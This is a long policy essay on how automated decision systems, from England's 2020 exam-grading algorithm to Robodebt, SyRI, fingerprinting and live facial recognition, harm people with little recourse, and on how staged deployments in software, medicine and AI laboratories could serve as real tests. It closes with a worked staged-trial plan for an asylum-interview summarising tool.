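Ministers tried to save the system by letting students appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published the rules for these appeals at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August, with the education department's agreement. That evening the education secretary phoned to object, and Ofqual's board met at about ten and withdrew the rules. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, gave this account in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). He said it had begun to look as though 85 or 90 per cent of candidates would get their teachers' grades anyway. Ofqual gave up on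 the system on Sunday, and on Monday 17 August the government announced that every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the system's grade.

Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, wrote that Ofqual had known about the advantage for small classes before the protests. It had also estimated that about 0.2 per cent of grades were likely to be wrong because a bright student attended a school with poor past results, and it left those cases to the appeals process. Yet the government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, blamed anomalies "that had not been anticipated by Ofqual". The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that the regulators had done little human checking of individual grades before results day.

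A targeted search would have helped the bright students more than a small random audit, which would not have helped much because catching even one error at a rate of 0.2 per cent takes about 1,500 cases. Ofqual had considered looking for schools with generally modest estimates but one student far ahead of the rest, and asking the exam boards to tell those students they had a good case for appeal.

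Some of the protesters' claims were also doubtful, including the common belief that the model had marked down poor students in particular. Ofqual's *Annex Q* shows similar reductions across social groups overall, with larger cuts for better-off students at the top grades and for poorer students at lower grades. Taylor also pointed out that private schools would have gained even more from unadjusted teachers' grades. The protests were still justified, because a model that gets four maths grades in ten wrong should not decide who goes to university.

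### From launch to withdrawal

The exam grades lasted four days, which is very short compared with other systems. Redden and colleagues give the dates for PRECOBS, a burglary-prediction system used by police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

| System | Whom it affected | In use | Time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades, England | School and college students | 13–17 August 2020 | 4 days | Protests and legal threats |
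| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Welfare applicants | 2023 | Under a year | The city's own evaluation |
| MiDAS automatic fraud findings, Michigan | Unemployment claimants | October 2013–August 2015 | 22 months | The agency, after claimants sued |
| Robodebt at full scale, Australia | Current and former claimants | September 2016–November 2019 | 3 years 2 months | Court cases and legal advice |
| PRECOBS, Baden-Württemberg | Residents of policed areas | 2015–2019 | About 4 years | The state, after an independent review |
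| Visa streaming, UK | Visa applicants | 2015–August 2020 | About 5 years | The Home Office, before a court hearing |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Residents of mostly poor areas | 2014–February 2020 | 5 to 6 years | A court ruling |

The failures in the table that took longest to come to light mostly affected people with little recourse, which fits the claim that such people's problems are found later. But seven systems are too few to establish a pattern, and Amsterdam's welfare applicants had no more power than Rotterdam's. Amsterdam found the problem within months because it measured the model's errors. The table also leaves out every faulty system that is still running, so it probably understates how long failures last.

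These times combine two delays: the time to discover the problem and the time for the operator to act on it. Newspapers were reporting wrong Robodebt demands by January 2017, about four months after the scheme reached full scale, but the government took almost three more years to stop it. Ofqual knew about its anomalies before it issued any grades, and backed down four days after issuing them. Both operators had the information early, but Ofqual responded sooner because it faced more pressure. For visa streaming and SyRI, secrecy made the first delay much longer, because people did not know that a system had rated them.

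Several things besides recourse could explain why the exam grades were withdrawn so quickly. Students all received their results on the same morning, and many could compare them with their teachers' predictions. A person with a Robodebt letter had no easy way to know that thousands of others had received similar demands. University places also depended on the grades, so a correction in October would have come too late.

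Reversal was also unusually easy. Ofqual already had a complete set of teachers' grades to use instead, whereas the Australian government had to give up its expected savings and repay hundreds of millions of dollars. Students had also seen from Scotland's retreat that protest could work.

The students did not have especially good legal recourse either, and their lawyers were demanding a better appeal route. Many of those awaiting GCSE results were too young to vote, but parents, teachers and newspapers supported them, and members of Parliament heard from families in every constituency. The episode is therefore better evidence that political voice and visibility matter than that a right of appeal does.

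The Post Office scandal shows that even respectable people can wait a long time for an error to be corrected. From 1999, the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults could make money appear to be missing from branches. The High Court did not rule that the system had serious defects until December 2019, 20 years later. By then, courts had convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, many of them well-regarded local shopkeepers. Courts had presumed that the computer was working properly, and sub-postmasters could not prove otherwise without access to its records. Many also believed that they were the only one with a problem.

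### Charities and test cases

Charities and campaigning lawyers expose failures that the people affected could not have exposed alone. Civil society groups contributed to 26 of the 61 decisions that Redden and colleagues counted, and lawsuits by such groups ended SyRI. One organisation with a good legal argument can challenge a whole system in court and stop a practice that harmed thousands of people who never complained.

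This is a strong objection to any claim that failures among such people never come to light, but a weaker one to the claim that they come to light late. The campaign group Foxglove backed the challenges to both the exam grades and the visa-streaming tool, according to SMK, a charity that supports campaigners. The government abandoned both systems in August 2020, when the exam algorithm had been issuing grades for four days and the visa tool had been rating applicants for about five years. Since the same group supported both challenges, its skill cannot explain the difference. The exam algorithm was national news before it issued any grades, while the visa tool operated out of applicants' sight.

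Lawsuits also reveal less about errors than they seem to. Neither the visa challenge nor the SyRI case established how often the system was wrong. Campaign groups reasonably choose the argument most likely to win, which may be about privacy or discrimination, and a win on those grounds leaves the error rate unknown.

Test cases are also harder to bring against a model's scattered mistakes than against a single rule such as Robodebt's averaging of income. And somebody has to know the system exists before they can challenge it, which is why the inspectors' reports on the visa tool mattered.

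## Whether systems and lessons pass to the wider population

Campaigners often tell people who will never claim asylum or go to prison that they should worry about the AI used in asylum systems and prisons, because it will eventually be used on them too. This warning combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that systems tried on people with little recourse later spread to everyone else. The other is that a system's results in the first group predict its results in the next.

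### Colonial methods returning home

The idea that methods used on one group later spread to the wider population is older than AI. In 1936 the Trinidadian writer George Padmore called the colonies a "breeding ground" for the fascist mentality then seen in Europe, according to Goethe-Institut's *Policing and Colonialism*. The poet Aimé Césaire made the argument famous in 1950. Verso Books' *The Imperial Boomerang* summarises his view as being that Hitler had used on Europeans the methods that Europe had previously reserved for its colonies. A year later the political theorist Hannah Arendt called this a boomerang effect. In a 1976 lecture the French philosopher Michel Foucault generalised the idea, arguing that Europe exported its techniques of government to the colonies and then brought the colonial versions home.

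Césaire and Arendt were explaining fascism, and they thought part of what had come home was a habit of treating some people as less than human. That is hard to test with the launch dates of computer systems. Later scholars have also questioned the idea that methods simply go abroad and come back. Morefield, in *Beyond boomerang*, argues that this misses how racist state power inside the United States and its expressions abroad shape each other. An essay on the treatment of Muslims, also called *The imperial boomerang*, describes a loop in which Western states bring colonial methods home, refine them on Muslim minorities and then apply them abroad again. On that account, the methods mostly circulate among people with little recourse.

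Eubanks's version, which began with Dorothy Allen's warning in 2000, is a prediction, so it is easier to test. She told Knowledge at Wharton that once designers have tested their tools in low-rights environments, "they'll come for everyone". She thought the designers were already aiming at programmes that the middle class uses, such as Social Security and Medicare. She was partly right about Medicare. In January 2026 the US government began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. But private insurers had required advance approval for years, so the practice seems to have come from them rather than from welfare offices.

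### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting is probably the best-documented case of a technique moving from a colony to the country that ruled it. In 1858 William Herschel, a British magistrate in Bengal, had the road contractor Rajyadhar Konai press his inked hand on a contract. In *The Origin of Finger-Printing* (1916), Herschel recalled that he wanted to frighten Konai out of ever denying his signature. For almost 20 years afterwards, he privately collected prints from "all sorts and conditions of men", including judges, a police chief and a maharaja.

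In 1877 Herschel, by then in charge of the Hooghly district, began officially taking fingerprints from pensioners, people registering deeds and convicted prisoners. He had worried that Hindus would object on religious grounds, and was pleased when nobody did. "No one ever hesitated to do as he was told," he wrote. That is weak evidence of consent, since he controlled the pensions and the jail, although some people took copies home to talk about.

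Edward Henry, the head of the Bengal police, later introduced a practical way of classifying fingerprints. Times Higher Education's *A handy detection method at tips of imperial fingers* (2004), a review of a history of fingerprinting, dates the first conviction to a Bengal murder trial in 1897. Henry joined London's Metropolitan Police in 1901 and set up a fingerprint branch there.

In Britain, though, compulsory fingerprinting was largely limited to suspects and convicts. In 1902 a War Office committee rejected it for army recruits, partly because it might put men off enlisting. After the First World War the Treasury proposed fingerprinting pensioners, as Herschel had done in Hooghly, and two other departments refused because they expected public hostility. The identity cards of the Second World War carried a signature but no fingerprint. Many Britons now unlock their phones with a fingerprint,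 but they can use a passcode instead.

By 1920, Kenya's colonial government required African men who left their reserves to give fingerprints and carry an identity document, the *kipande*. *Biometrics, Race Making, and White Exceptionalism* (Weitzberg, 2020) describes how Africans protested for decades, until the government replaced the *kipande* in the late 1940s with fingerprint registration for everyone, including white settlers. The system reached people with power because Africans had demanded equal treatment and the government responded by fingerprinting more people. Kenya Law's *Registration of Persons Act* (1947) gives the starting date as 16 May 1949, and Kenya kept the law after independence.

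The settlers' objection reached Parliament in London twelve days before the law took effect, when a member asked why British subjects should suffer "such degradation" (Hansard, 1949). The minister had to answer in public but declined to intervene, saying that the law had wide local support. When another member raised the matter two years later, the answer was that everyone due for registration had to give prints (Hansard, 1951).

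A system's bad reputation can stop it from spreading. In October 1947 the colonial administration in Uganda began consulting on an identity card for Africans, but dropped the plan about two months later. *A kipande for Ugandans?* finds that arguments over the hated card in neighbouring Kenya affected the outcome.

### Tags, sensors and faces

The history of electronic monitoring is also evidence of a narrower kind of spread, from people in a war zone to people crossing a border. Jefferson (2022), in *Information Technology, Surveillance, and Race in the US*, describes how the US immigration service put up an electronic fence at the Mexican border in 1970, using a system the military had developed to detect enemy movements in Vietnam.

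Electronic tags took a similar path. Over four decades, they have mostly passed from one group under state control to another. A judge in New Mexico ordered the first offender to wear one in 1983, and Jefferson links their later growth to overcrowded prisons, which released people early on condition that they wore a tag. By the mid-2000s, American and British immigration authorities were tagging people too. Tags perhaps came closest to the general public in 2020, when Hong Kong put electronic wristbands on arriving travellers during their quarantine, a practice it later ended.

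Border facial recognition has reached a much wider public, but it didn't start with people who had few rights. By the late 2000s, some airports were comparing ordinary travellers' faces with their passport photographs. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reports that the American immigration agency was using border technology to identify people in the street. Agents then used a face-scanning phone app, Mobile Fortify, during a large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes a dragnet that could reach both immigrants and citizens.

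This is function creep, the extension of a system to purposes or people it was not introduced for. The consequences became harsher as the technology moved from airports to city streets. A traveller whom an airport camera fails to recognise can show an officer a passport, but someone walking to work in Minneapolis may not be carrying one.

Travellers are meanwhile getting more convenient versions. US Customs and Border Protection wants cameras at 38 airport terminals that recognise people as they walk through, according to *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026). These would be for members of a fast-track scheme who have passed background checks. The agency has also tested walk-through cameras on pedestrians leaving the country by land, according to *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* (Kimery,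 2026).

### Systems that stayed put

Tracing widely used techniques back to their origins will always show that they spread, because this method leaves out the techniques that didn't. The iBorderCtrl lie detector, ICE's Hurricane Score, the Dutch SyRI programme and Indiana's automated welfare system all ended without reaching the general public.

For a fair count, researchers would list every system that agencies first used on people with weak recourse in, say, 2010 to 2015, whatever became of it, and follow each one for ten years. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as spread. Indiana's contract ended, for example, but other states went on automating their welfare offices with different software. The researchers would also have to decide whether to count a fingerprint reader that its owner can switch off.

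The count would also need a comparison group. If one in five systems that begin among people with weak recourse later reach a wider public, and the same share of systems that begin elsewhere move on to new groups, then starting among people with weak recourse does not affect whether a system spreads. Nobody appears to have made such a count. Redden and colleagues' list of 61 cancelled systems cannot replace it, because the list leaves out every system that survived.

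Even when an AI tool reaches the wider population as predicted, it may not have spread from the group it was first used on. The sociologist Derya Ozkul, interviewed in Context's *Algorithms tested on migrants should worry citizens too*, said that the tools now used on migrants could soon appear in courts and doctors' appointments. The British courts service now has a summarising tool. But office workers had such tools before the Home Office did, so both the courts service and the Home Office probably adopted a technology that was already common.

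### The same tool in a different population

When a system does spread, its results in the first group may still be a poor guide to its results in the second, even if the operator measured them carefully and everyone affected could complain.

Two figures describe how well a tool separates cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Imagine a tool that flags files in which someone has broken a benefit rule, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. A city uses it first on welfare claimants, 20 per cent of whose files contain a breach, which is close to what Rotterdam found when it checked people at random. The city then extends the tool to another group, in which only 2 per cent of files contain one. (The figures other than Rotterdam's are invented.)

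| Per 10,000 files | Welfare claimants | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a breach | 2,000 | 200 |
| Breaches flagged | 1,600 | 160 |
| Breaches missed | 400 | 40 |
| Sound files flagged by mistake | 800 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are false | 33% | 86% |

If *b* is the share of files with a breach, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

share of flags that are false = (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *c*)(1 − *b*) + *sb*]

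The tool works equally well in both groups, and an honest person in either has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged. But investigators who learned from the first group that two flags in three are right would find that only one in seven is right in the second. Wrong flags waste investigators' time if they only look at the file, but if they stop payments because of a flag, they punish six innocent people for each guilty one.

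A city that began with the second group and then moved to welfare claimants could overlook a different problem. It would miss only 40 breaches in the first group's 10,000 files and might think the tool caught nearly everything, but it would miss 400 among welfare claimants.

An operator that knows how common breaches are in the next group can correct for this by putting the new figure into the formula. Correction is harder when sensitivity or specificity changes too. For example, the Home Office's age-estimation software misjudges West African teenagers much more often than Eastern European ones, so nobody could have worked out the error rate for one group from the results for the other.

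People's behaviour can also affect how often a system makes mistakes. The error rate of Michigan's fraud system depended partly on how many people answered its questionnaire in time, so the same software would probably have made fewer false findings among taxpayers with accountants. A trial of Robodebt on people with steady salaries might have gone smoothly and revealed nothing about casual workers. Trying a system first on people with strong recourse therefore does not guarantee that its faults will be found.

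Some findings from a small group apply to the wider population. Herschel took a fingerprint from a district police superintendent, Charles Howard, in 1862 and another in 1908, and the pattern had persisted. Finger ridges last for the same biological reasons whatever a person's social position, so prints from a few of Herschel's friends were useful evidence about everyone's. The prints did not show how often a clerk would make a wrong match, which depends on the quality of the prints and the number of people in the files.

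### Whom the warning is for

The warning that "it will reach you too" unpleasantly implies that harm to migrants or claimants matters mainly as an early sign of harm to somebody else. Ozkul comes close to accepting this in her interview when she says people should think about the technology "even if they don't care about asylum seekers".

The reply is that the warning is aimed at people who could act but have not yet found a reason to. Someone can use it and still believe that the harm to asylum seekers is reason enough to act. Dorothy Allen made the argument herself, and Eubanks thought it generous of her. The warning can also work, judging by Indiana, where opposition grew once the failures affected people's grandparents.

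Relying on this argument is risky, though. If the system doesn't spread, listeners lose their reason to act. And people who fear for themselves may ask only for an exemption. The member of Parliament who complained about fingerprinting in Kenya spoke up for British settlers, although African men had already been giving their fingerprints for about 30 years.

A thought experiment can separate the question of whether a system spreads from the question of whether it is overseen. Suppose a remote prison uses a risk score to decide whom to hold in isolation, and errors in the score lead it to wrongly isolate 100 people a year. None of them can get a complaint heard. In one version, the government hears no complaints, takes this as a good sign, and gives the score to every criminal court, where defence lawyers expose the fault within a month. In the other, nobody else ever uses the score. The prison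 closes after ten years, having wrongly isolated 1,000 people, and nobody ever discovers the fault.

Oversight failed in both versions, even though the fault spread only in the first. The prisoners are worse off in the second, because the fault never affected anyone with a lawyer. The prison had a duty to find out whether it was isolating the right people, and that duty did not depend on what the courts might do later.

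The lack of complaints also misleads the prison in the second version. Each year the governor renews the score because the prison received no complaints the year before, and another 100 people go into isolation. A first stage without complaints can therefore lead to harm even if the system never reaches the wider public, because the next people at risk may be next year's prisoners.

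## What a first stage must do to count as a test

The governor in that example uses the risk score for ten years and learns nothing about it. Staged deployment should limit how many people a faulty system can harm and produce evidence for deciding whether anyone else gets it. A small launch limits the harm, but it is a test only if the result can change what happens next. Robodebt's pilots did not count as tests because nobody properly evaluated them before the scheme went to full scale.

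### Who goes first in software, medicine and AI laboratories

Software engineers call a cautious release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than people. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending a small share of users' requests to the new version of a service and the rest to the old one, then comparing the two. If the new version receives 5 per cent of all requests and fails on 20 per cent of those, only 1 per cent of all requests fail, instead of 20 per cent. An automatic rule can withdraw the new version when its error rate rises too far above the old one's.

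A web server records some kinds of failure without any user having to complain, but it misses others. If a benefits website wrongly tells a woman that she is entitled to nothing, and the page loads in half a second, the server logs a success. Google advises choosing at most a dozen measures, the ones that best indicate problems users would notice. An agency that followed this advice would count wrong refusals before it counted slow pages.

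A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen healthy, paid volunteers, so that researchers can find a safe dose. They then give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In the third phase they randomly assign each patient in a larger group to either the new drug or the usual treatment, and after approval they keep looking for rarer side effects. Participants can leave at any time, and the regulator can stop the trial. Even a very small first stage can expose too many people at once. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 one after another on the same morning, and all six became critically ill. Regulators now advise waiting after the first person receives a drug before giving it to anyone else.

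The statistician David Spiegelhalter has applied these phases to algorithms. Phase I measures accuracy on existing data, Phase II compares the algorithm with human experts, and Phase III checks whether using it does more good than harm. Yeung and Li, in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, cite his finding that published evaluations of medical and policing algorithms almost all stop at Phase I.

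AI laboratories have staged releases by limiting either which model they release or who can use it. OpenAI took the first approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, which it released in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company watched public forums for signs of misuse while four outside institutions studied the model's risks. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but hardly anyone attempting it, which helped persuade it to release the full model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the most skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are hard to observe. Seeing few attempts on public forums was therefore weak evidence about the groups OpenAI had most reason to fear.

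A stage can also end before the developer decides to end it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and that the model itself leaked 12 days later.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them and promises up to $100 million in free use. The first users were some of the best-resourced organisations in the world, which is another counter-example to the claim that new systems start with people who cannot object, though an unsurprising one because early access was an advantage. *Claude Mythos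 Preview Raises Security Worries* is more sceptical of the restriction, comparing it to OpenAI's publicity for GPT-2.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They could report any problem to Anthropic and stop using the model at any time. But their use of the model could show little about the danger that had led Anthropic to restrict it, because a bank checking its own code does not behave like a criminal attacking someone else's.

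On 2 June Anthropic announced a second group of about 150 organisations and said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with its strongest safeguards so far. The second group can hardly have influenced that decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cites thousands of hours that the company's staff, government testers and outside firms spent trying to break the safeguards.

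Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards, and argues that weaker models could have found the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to terms that included looking for security risks and reporting malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic fairly complained that the original order gave no specific reasons. Still, someone outside the company was able to halt the system within hours, and nobody has acted that quickly for the asylum seekers whose interviews the Home Office summarises.

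| | Who goes first | What they measure | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software canary | A small share of users | Errors and delays, compared with the old version | Engineers or an automatic rule |
| Drug trial | Volunteers, usually healthy and paid | Side effects, then benefit compared with the usual treatment | Researchers, an ethics committee or the regulator; each volunteer can also leave |
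| GPT-2 | Anyone, starting with the weakest version | Signs of misuse | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 selected organisations | Security flaws found | Anthropic; the US government stopped its successor |

In most of these cases the person using the product also bears much of the risk, but an asylum caseworker who uses a summarising tool bears almost none. Medicine is the best model for such a tool, because its rules protect the person who would be harmed, whoever gives the treatment.

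### What medicine learned from its abuses

In 1972, officials at the US drug regulator estimated that American drug companies tested more than 90 per cent of new drugs on prisoners first. Eubanks and Molnar accuse AI developers of a similar practice.

The same year, journalists exposed the Tuskegee study. Since 1932 the US Public Health Service had been observing about 400 poor Black men in Alabama who had syphilis. Doctors told them they were being treated for "bad blood" and kept penicillin from them long after it had become the standard cure. Because the men did not know they were in a study, they could not complain about it. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected internally for years before he went to the press.

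Congress responded by setting up a national commission, which published its principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979). The report recalled Tuskegee and the Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners. It also described an older injustice, in which poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burden of research while private patients got most of the benefit. *The Belmont Report* said researchers should not choose people for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". It also said that if research carries risks and offers no treatment, less burdened people should accept those risks first, unless the research directly concerns the conditions of the more burdened group.

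The rules on research with prisoners are stricter. Under regulations HHS introduced in 1978, a study the department funds or conducts must fall into one of a few categories, such as low-risk research on prison life or research likely to improve the participants' health. The board that approves the study must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative, and most of its other members must have no connection with the prison. The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept. Parole boards must ignore whether someone took part, and any reward must be small enough that prisoners can still weigh the risks properly.

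Under these rules, a board with a prisoners' representative would review Michigan's plan to test a violence predictor and ask whether free people would accept the risk of tighter confinement because of an unproven score. But the rules cover only research that HHS funds or conducts, so a prison system introducing its own software can avoid them.

*The Belmont Report* defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. By that definition, an agency that introduces a system without trying to learn anything is not doing research, so it escapes the review that a careful experiment would face. The commission also declined to make policy on social experiments and left that to a successor.

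Welfare claimants then lost much of the protection they might have had. After a court required ethics review of a Georgia plan to charge Medicaid patients small fees, HHS issued *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects From Regulations* (1983). It exempted studies of public benefit programmes, including the procedures for obtaining benefits. NDSU's *Exemption Category 5* reproduces a version still in use. The exemption treats a new way of accusing people of fraud the same as a new form, though only the form is the kind of routine change for which a full review would be absurd.

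### Four trials of live facial recognition

Yeung and Li argue that anyone who tests technology on the public has three duties. The epistemic duty is to produce reliable knowledge, which requires stating in advance the purpose of the test and the criteria for success. The ethical duty is to protect people from harm, usually by getting their informed consent. The legal duty is to establish that the test is lawful before it starts.

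They apply these duties to trials of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd and software alerts the police when a face resembles one on a watchlist.

| Trial | People scanned | Consent | What the trial measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2016–19 | Passers-by at ten police operations | No | Correct and false alerts, arrests | Police approached people 27 times after alerts; 10 alerts were correct |
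| South Wales, 2017–20 | Crowds at 69 operations, including football matches and a protest | No | "Overall utility" | Poor photographs on the watchlist made results worse; effect on crime unknown |
| Berlin, 2017–18 | 312 volunteers, then 201, and some other rail passengers | From volunteers; signs for others | How often three products recognised volunteers | Success rates from 12 to 65.8 per cent |
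| Nice, 2019 | Eight volunteers on the watchlist, and carnival visitors who chose that entrance | Yes | Recognition in staged scenes | Very little, with so few volunteers |

The trials with consenting volunteers could also measure accuracy better. In Berlin each volunteer carried a transmitter, so researchers knew when someone on the list had passed a camera and could count how often the software missed them. The London and South Wales police were looking for people who were actually wanted, and could not know how many had walked past undetected.

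Consent did not guarantee good conduct or honest reporting. Berlin's volunteers did not know that the transmitters also recorded speed and temperature, and the German interior ministry announced an accuracy of 80 per cent, which is higher than any figure in the range Yeung and Li report. In Nice, where a company supplied the software for free, the city declared success after three days with eight volunteers. Even if the software had recognised all eight every time, it might still have missed nearly a third of people in wider use.

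The British operations could show what police officers do with an alert, which tests on volunteers cannot. In London, five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old Black schoolboy and led him away by the wrists before establishing that the match was wrong. Police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face. Neither force had set out to measure such harms, and several of the legal problems came to light only because two academics observed the London trials. *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) reports that the academics' review could confirm only eight of 42 matches. That is a worse rate than 10 out of 27, partly because the review counted matches that officers had dismissed.

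London's trials are an example of a first stage that did not determine the next one. The watchlist grew from 42 people to 2,401 during the trials, which made their results hard to compare. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the technology would help make London safer, although its evaluation had no figures for missed suspects and no agreed measure of success. The police adopted the technology permanently in January 2020 without mentioning the findings in their announcement. Yeung and Li fear that tests like this become "show trials" that make a decision look scientific.

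In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Police use of the technology has still grown. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2025) reports that the Home Office announced ten more facial recognition vans for seven forces. In 2026 the High Court heard a challenge by Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner whom the London system had wrongly matched. Tech Policy Press reports that the court ruled on the force's general policy, not on what had happened to him.

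### When protection leaves people untested

Keeping people out of early trials can also harm them. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US drug regulator advised companies in 1977 to leave women who could become pregnant out of the earliest trials. It didn't withdraw that advice until 1993. The first large trials of Covid-19 vaccines excluded pregnant women, who were at higher risk of severe illness and then had to decide about vaccination with almost no trial data.

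Including people in a trial is not enough if nobody acts on the results. Women took part in the trials of the sleeping pill zolpidem, and signs that they clear it from their bodies more slowly than men were reportedly visible before the drug's approval in 1992. The FDA did not halve the recommended dose for women until 2013.

The same problem arises with AI. A company could test a summarising tool on recordings of office meetings and learn whether it invents sentences, but not how it handles an asylum interview in which the interpreter makes mistakes or a torture survivor tells her story out of order. Somebody has to try the tool on asylum interviews before caseworkers rely on it.

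The commission behind *The Belmont Report* saw this difficulty when it asked, in a 1976 report quoted by JCOIN (2024), whether prisoners received a fair share of the benefits of research as well as bearing a fair share of its burdens. *Research Methodology*, an encyclopedia entry, says that reviewers have often reduced justice to protecting the vulnerable. But the commission's exception for research on a group's own conditions is too loose for AI, because an agency could say that any welfare software concerns the conditions of welfare claimants. The agency should have to show that the trial needs these people, not just that they are convenient to use. For example, Securus needed prison calls to learn how prisoners arrange drug deliveries, but could have tested its transcription on paid volunteers.

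The objection defeats a rule that keeps vulnerable people out of every early stage, but it does not justify letting an untested system affect them. An agency can test a system on their cases without using its output. In shadow mode, the system processes real cases while officials decide them as usual, without seeing what it produced. Reviewers can then measure its mistakes without those mistakes affecting any decision. But they cannot learn this way how officials will behave once they have the output, and the system still uses people's private information.

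Using volunteers solves part of the privacy problem. But an asylum seeker may agree because she fears that refusing will count against her, and it is hard to prove to her that it won't. Refugees who already have permission to stay are freer to refuse, and they could offer their old interviews. But their claims all succeeded, so they are not typical claimants, and a trial cannot rely on them alone.

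Independent advocates can protect people who can't protect themselves. *The Belmont Report* says that anyone acting for a person unable to consent should be able to watch the research and withdraw them from it. The power to withdraw people matters more than a seat on a committee. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients, for example, opposed Smart Check, but the city tried it anyway.

Compensation gives the operator a reason to be careful, especially if people can claim it without proving fault. It works well when a benefit payment arrives a month late, but it does little for someone deported to a country where the police arrest her. Nobody gets compensation unless the operator looks for the people it has harmed. If the operator offered a large payment in advance, poor people might feel unable to turn it down.

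Shadow mode is the most useful of these protections because it finds errors before they can do damage. The others matter most once the system begins to affect decisions.

### A staged plan for an interview-summary tool

Suppose an immigration department wants to introduce a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The department, its thresholds and its staff are imaginary, but the workload figures come from the Home Office tool. It starts by publicly defining a serious error as an omission, addition or change that could affect whether a caseworker believes the claimant or thinks she is in danger.

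It also names the person who can halt the trial, Helen Marsh, a retired immigration judge whom the department pays but cannot dismiss while the trial lasts. She can order caseworkers to stop using the tool the same day, for any reason she is willing to publish, and the department needs her written agreement to start again. Caseworkers and claimants' lawyers can contact her directly. The trial also stops, without her order, if it reaches one of the limits below.

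| Stage | Cases | The trial stops if there are |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Old cases | 300 interviews from refugees who agree | Four or more serious errors |
| 2. Shadow mode | 1,500 current interviews: 300 in each of the four commonest languages, and 300 in others | Four or more serious errors in any language group, and again in a second sample of 300 |
| 3. Caseworker test | 600 readings of old cases, half with a summary that leaves out a key fact | At least 5 percentage points more missed facts among readers with the summary |
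| 4. Limited live use | 600 claimants, half with a summary | Four or more serious errors, or one wrong refusal sent out because of an error |
| 5. Wider use | All claimants, with 300 random checks a month | Four or more serious errors in a month |

In the first two stages, two specialists separately compare each summary with the full transcript. A tool that makes serious errors in 3 per cent of summaries has about a 2 per cent chance of staying within the limit of three faulty summaries in 300. A tool that makes them in 0.5 per cent has about a 93 per cent chance, but it would still exceed the limit in at least one of the five language groups nearly three times in ten, so the plan allows a second sample before stopping the trial.

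The third stage tests the claim that summaries do no harm because caseworkers read everything anyway. Sixty caseworkers each read ten old cases, five with a faulty summary and five with only the transcript. Suppose readers without a summary miss the key fact 10 per cent of the time. If the faulty summary raises this to 20 per cent, the trial will stop about 96 times in 100. If the summary makes no difference, the trial will still stop about twice in 100 by chance. The real odds would be slightly worse, because the same person's ten readings are not independent.

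In the fourth stage, the department tells claimants about the tool, and those whose interviews it summarises get a copy of the summary and two weeks to correct it. Claimants can refuse to have their interviews summarised, and the caseworker cannot tell who refused because half of the cases go ahead without a summary anyway. Specialists check each summary after the caseworker has drafted a decision but before the department sends it, so the trial can measure the tool's effect on caseworkers and still catch the tool's mistakes. The first 50 summaries go through before the others start, just as drug researchers leave a gap after the first volunteer, so that problems can show up before more people are affected.

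If all goes well, the department expands the tool's use in steps. When the underlying model is replaced with a new version, the department returns the tool to shadow mode, because the earlier results came from the old version.

Reading a transcript takes about 72 minutes without a summary, so the first four stages need about 5,800 hours of reading. That is less than the tool is supposed to save in a single month. At 17,500 cases a month and 23 minutes saved on each, it would save about 6,700 hours, and the monthly checks would use up about a tenth of that.

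Choosing the limit is a moral decision as well as a statistical one. A serious error in 1 per cent of summaries would affect 175 people a month, and claimants' advocates should have a say in whether that is tolerable. Because such errors could continue after the trial ends, claimants should keep receiving a copy of the summary.

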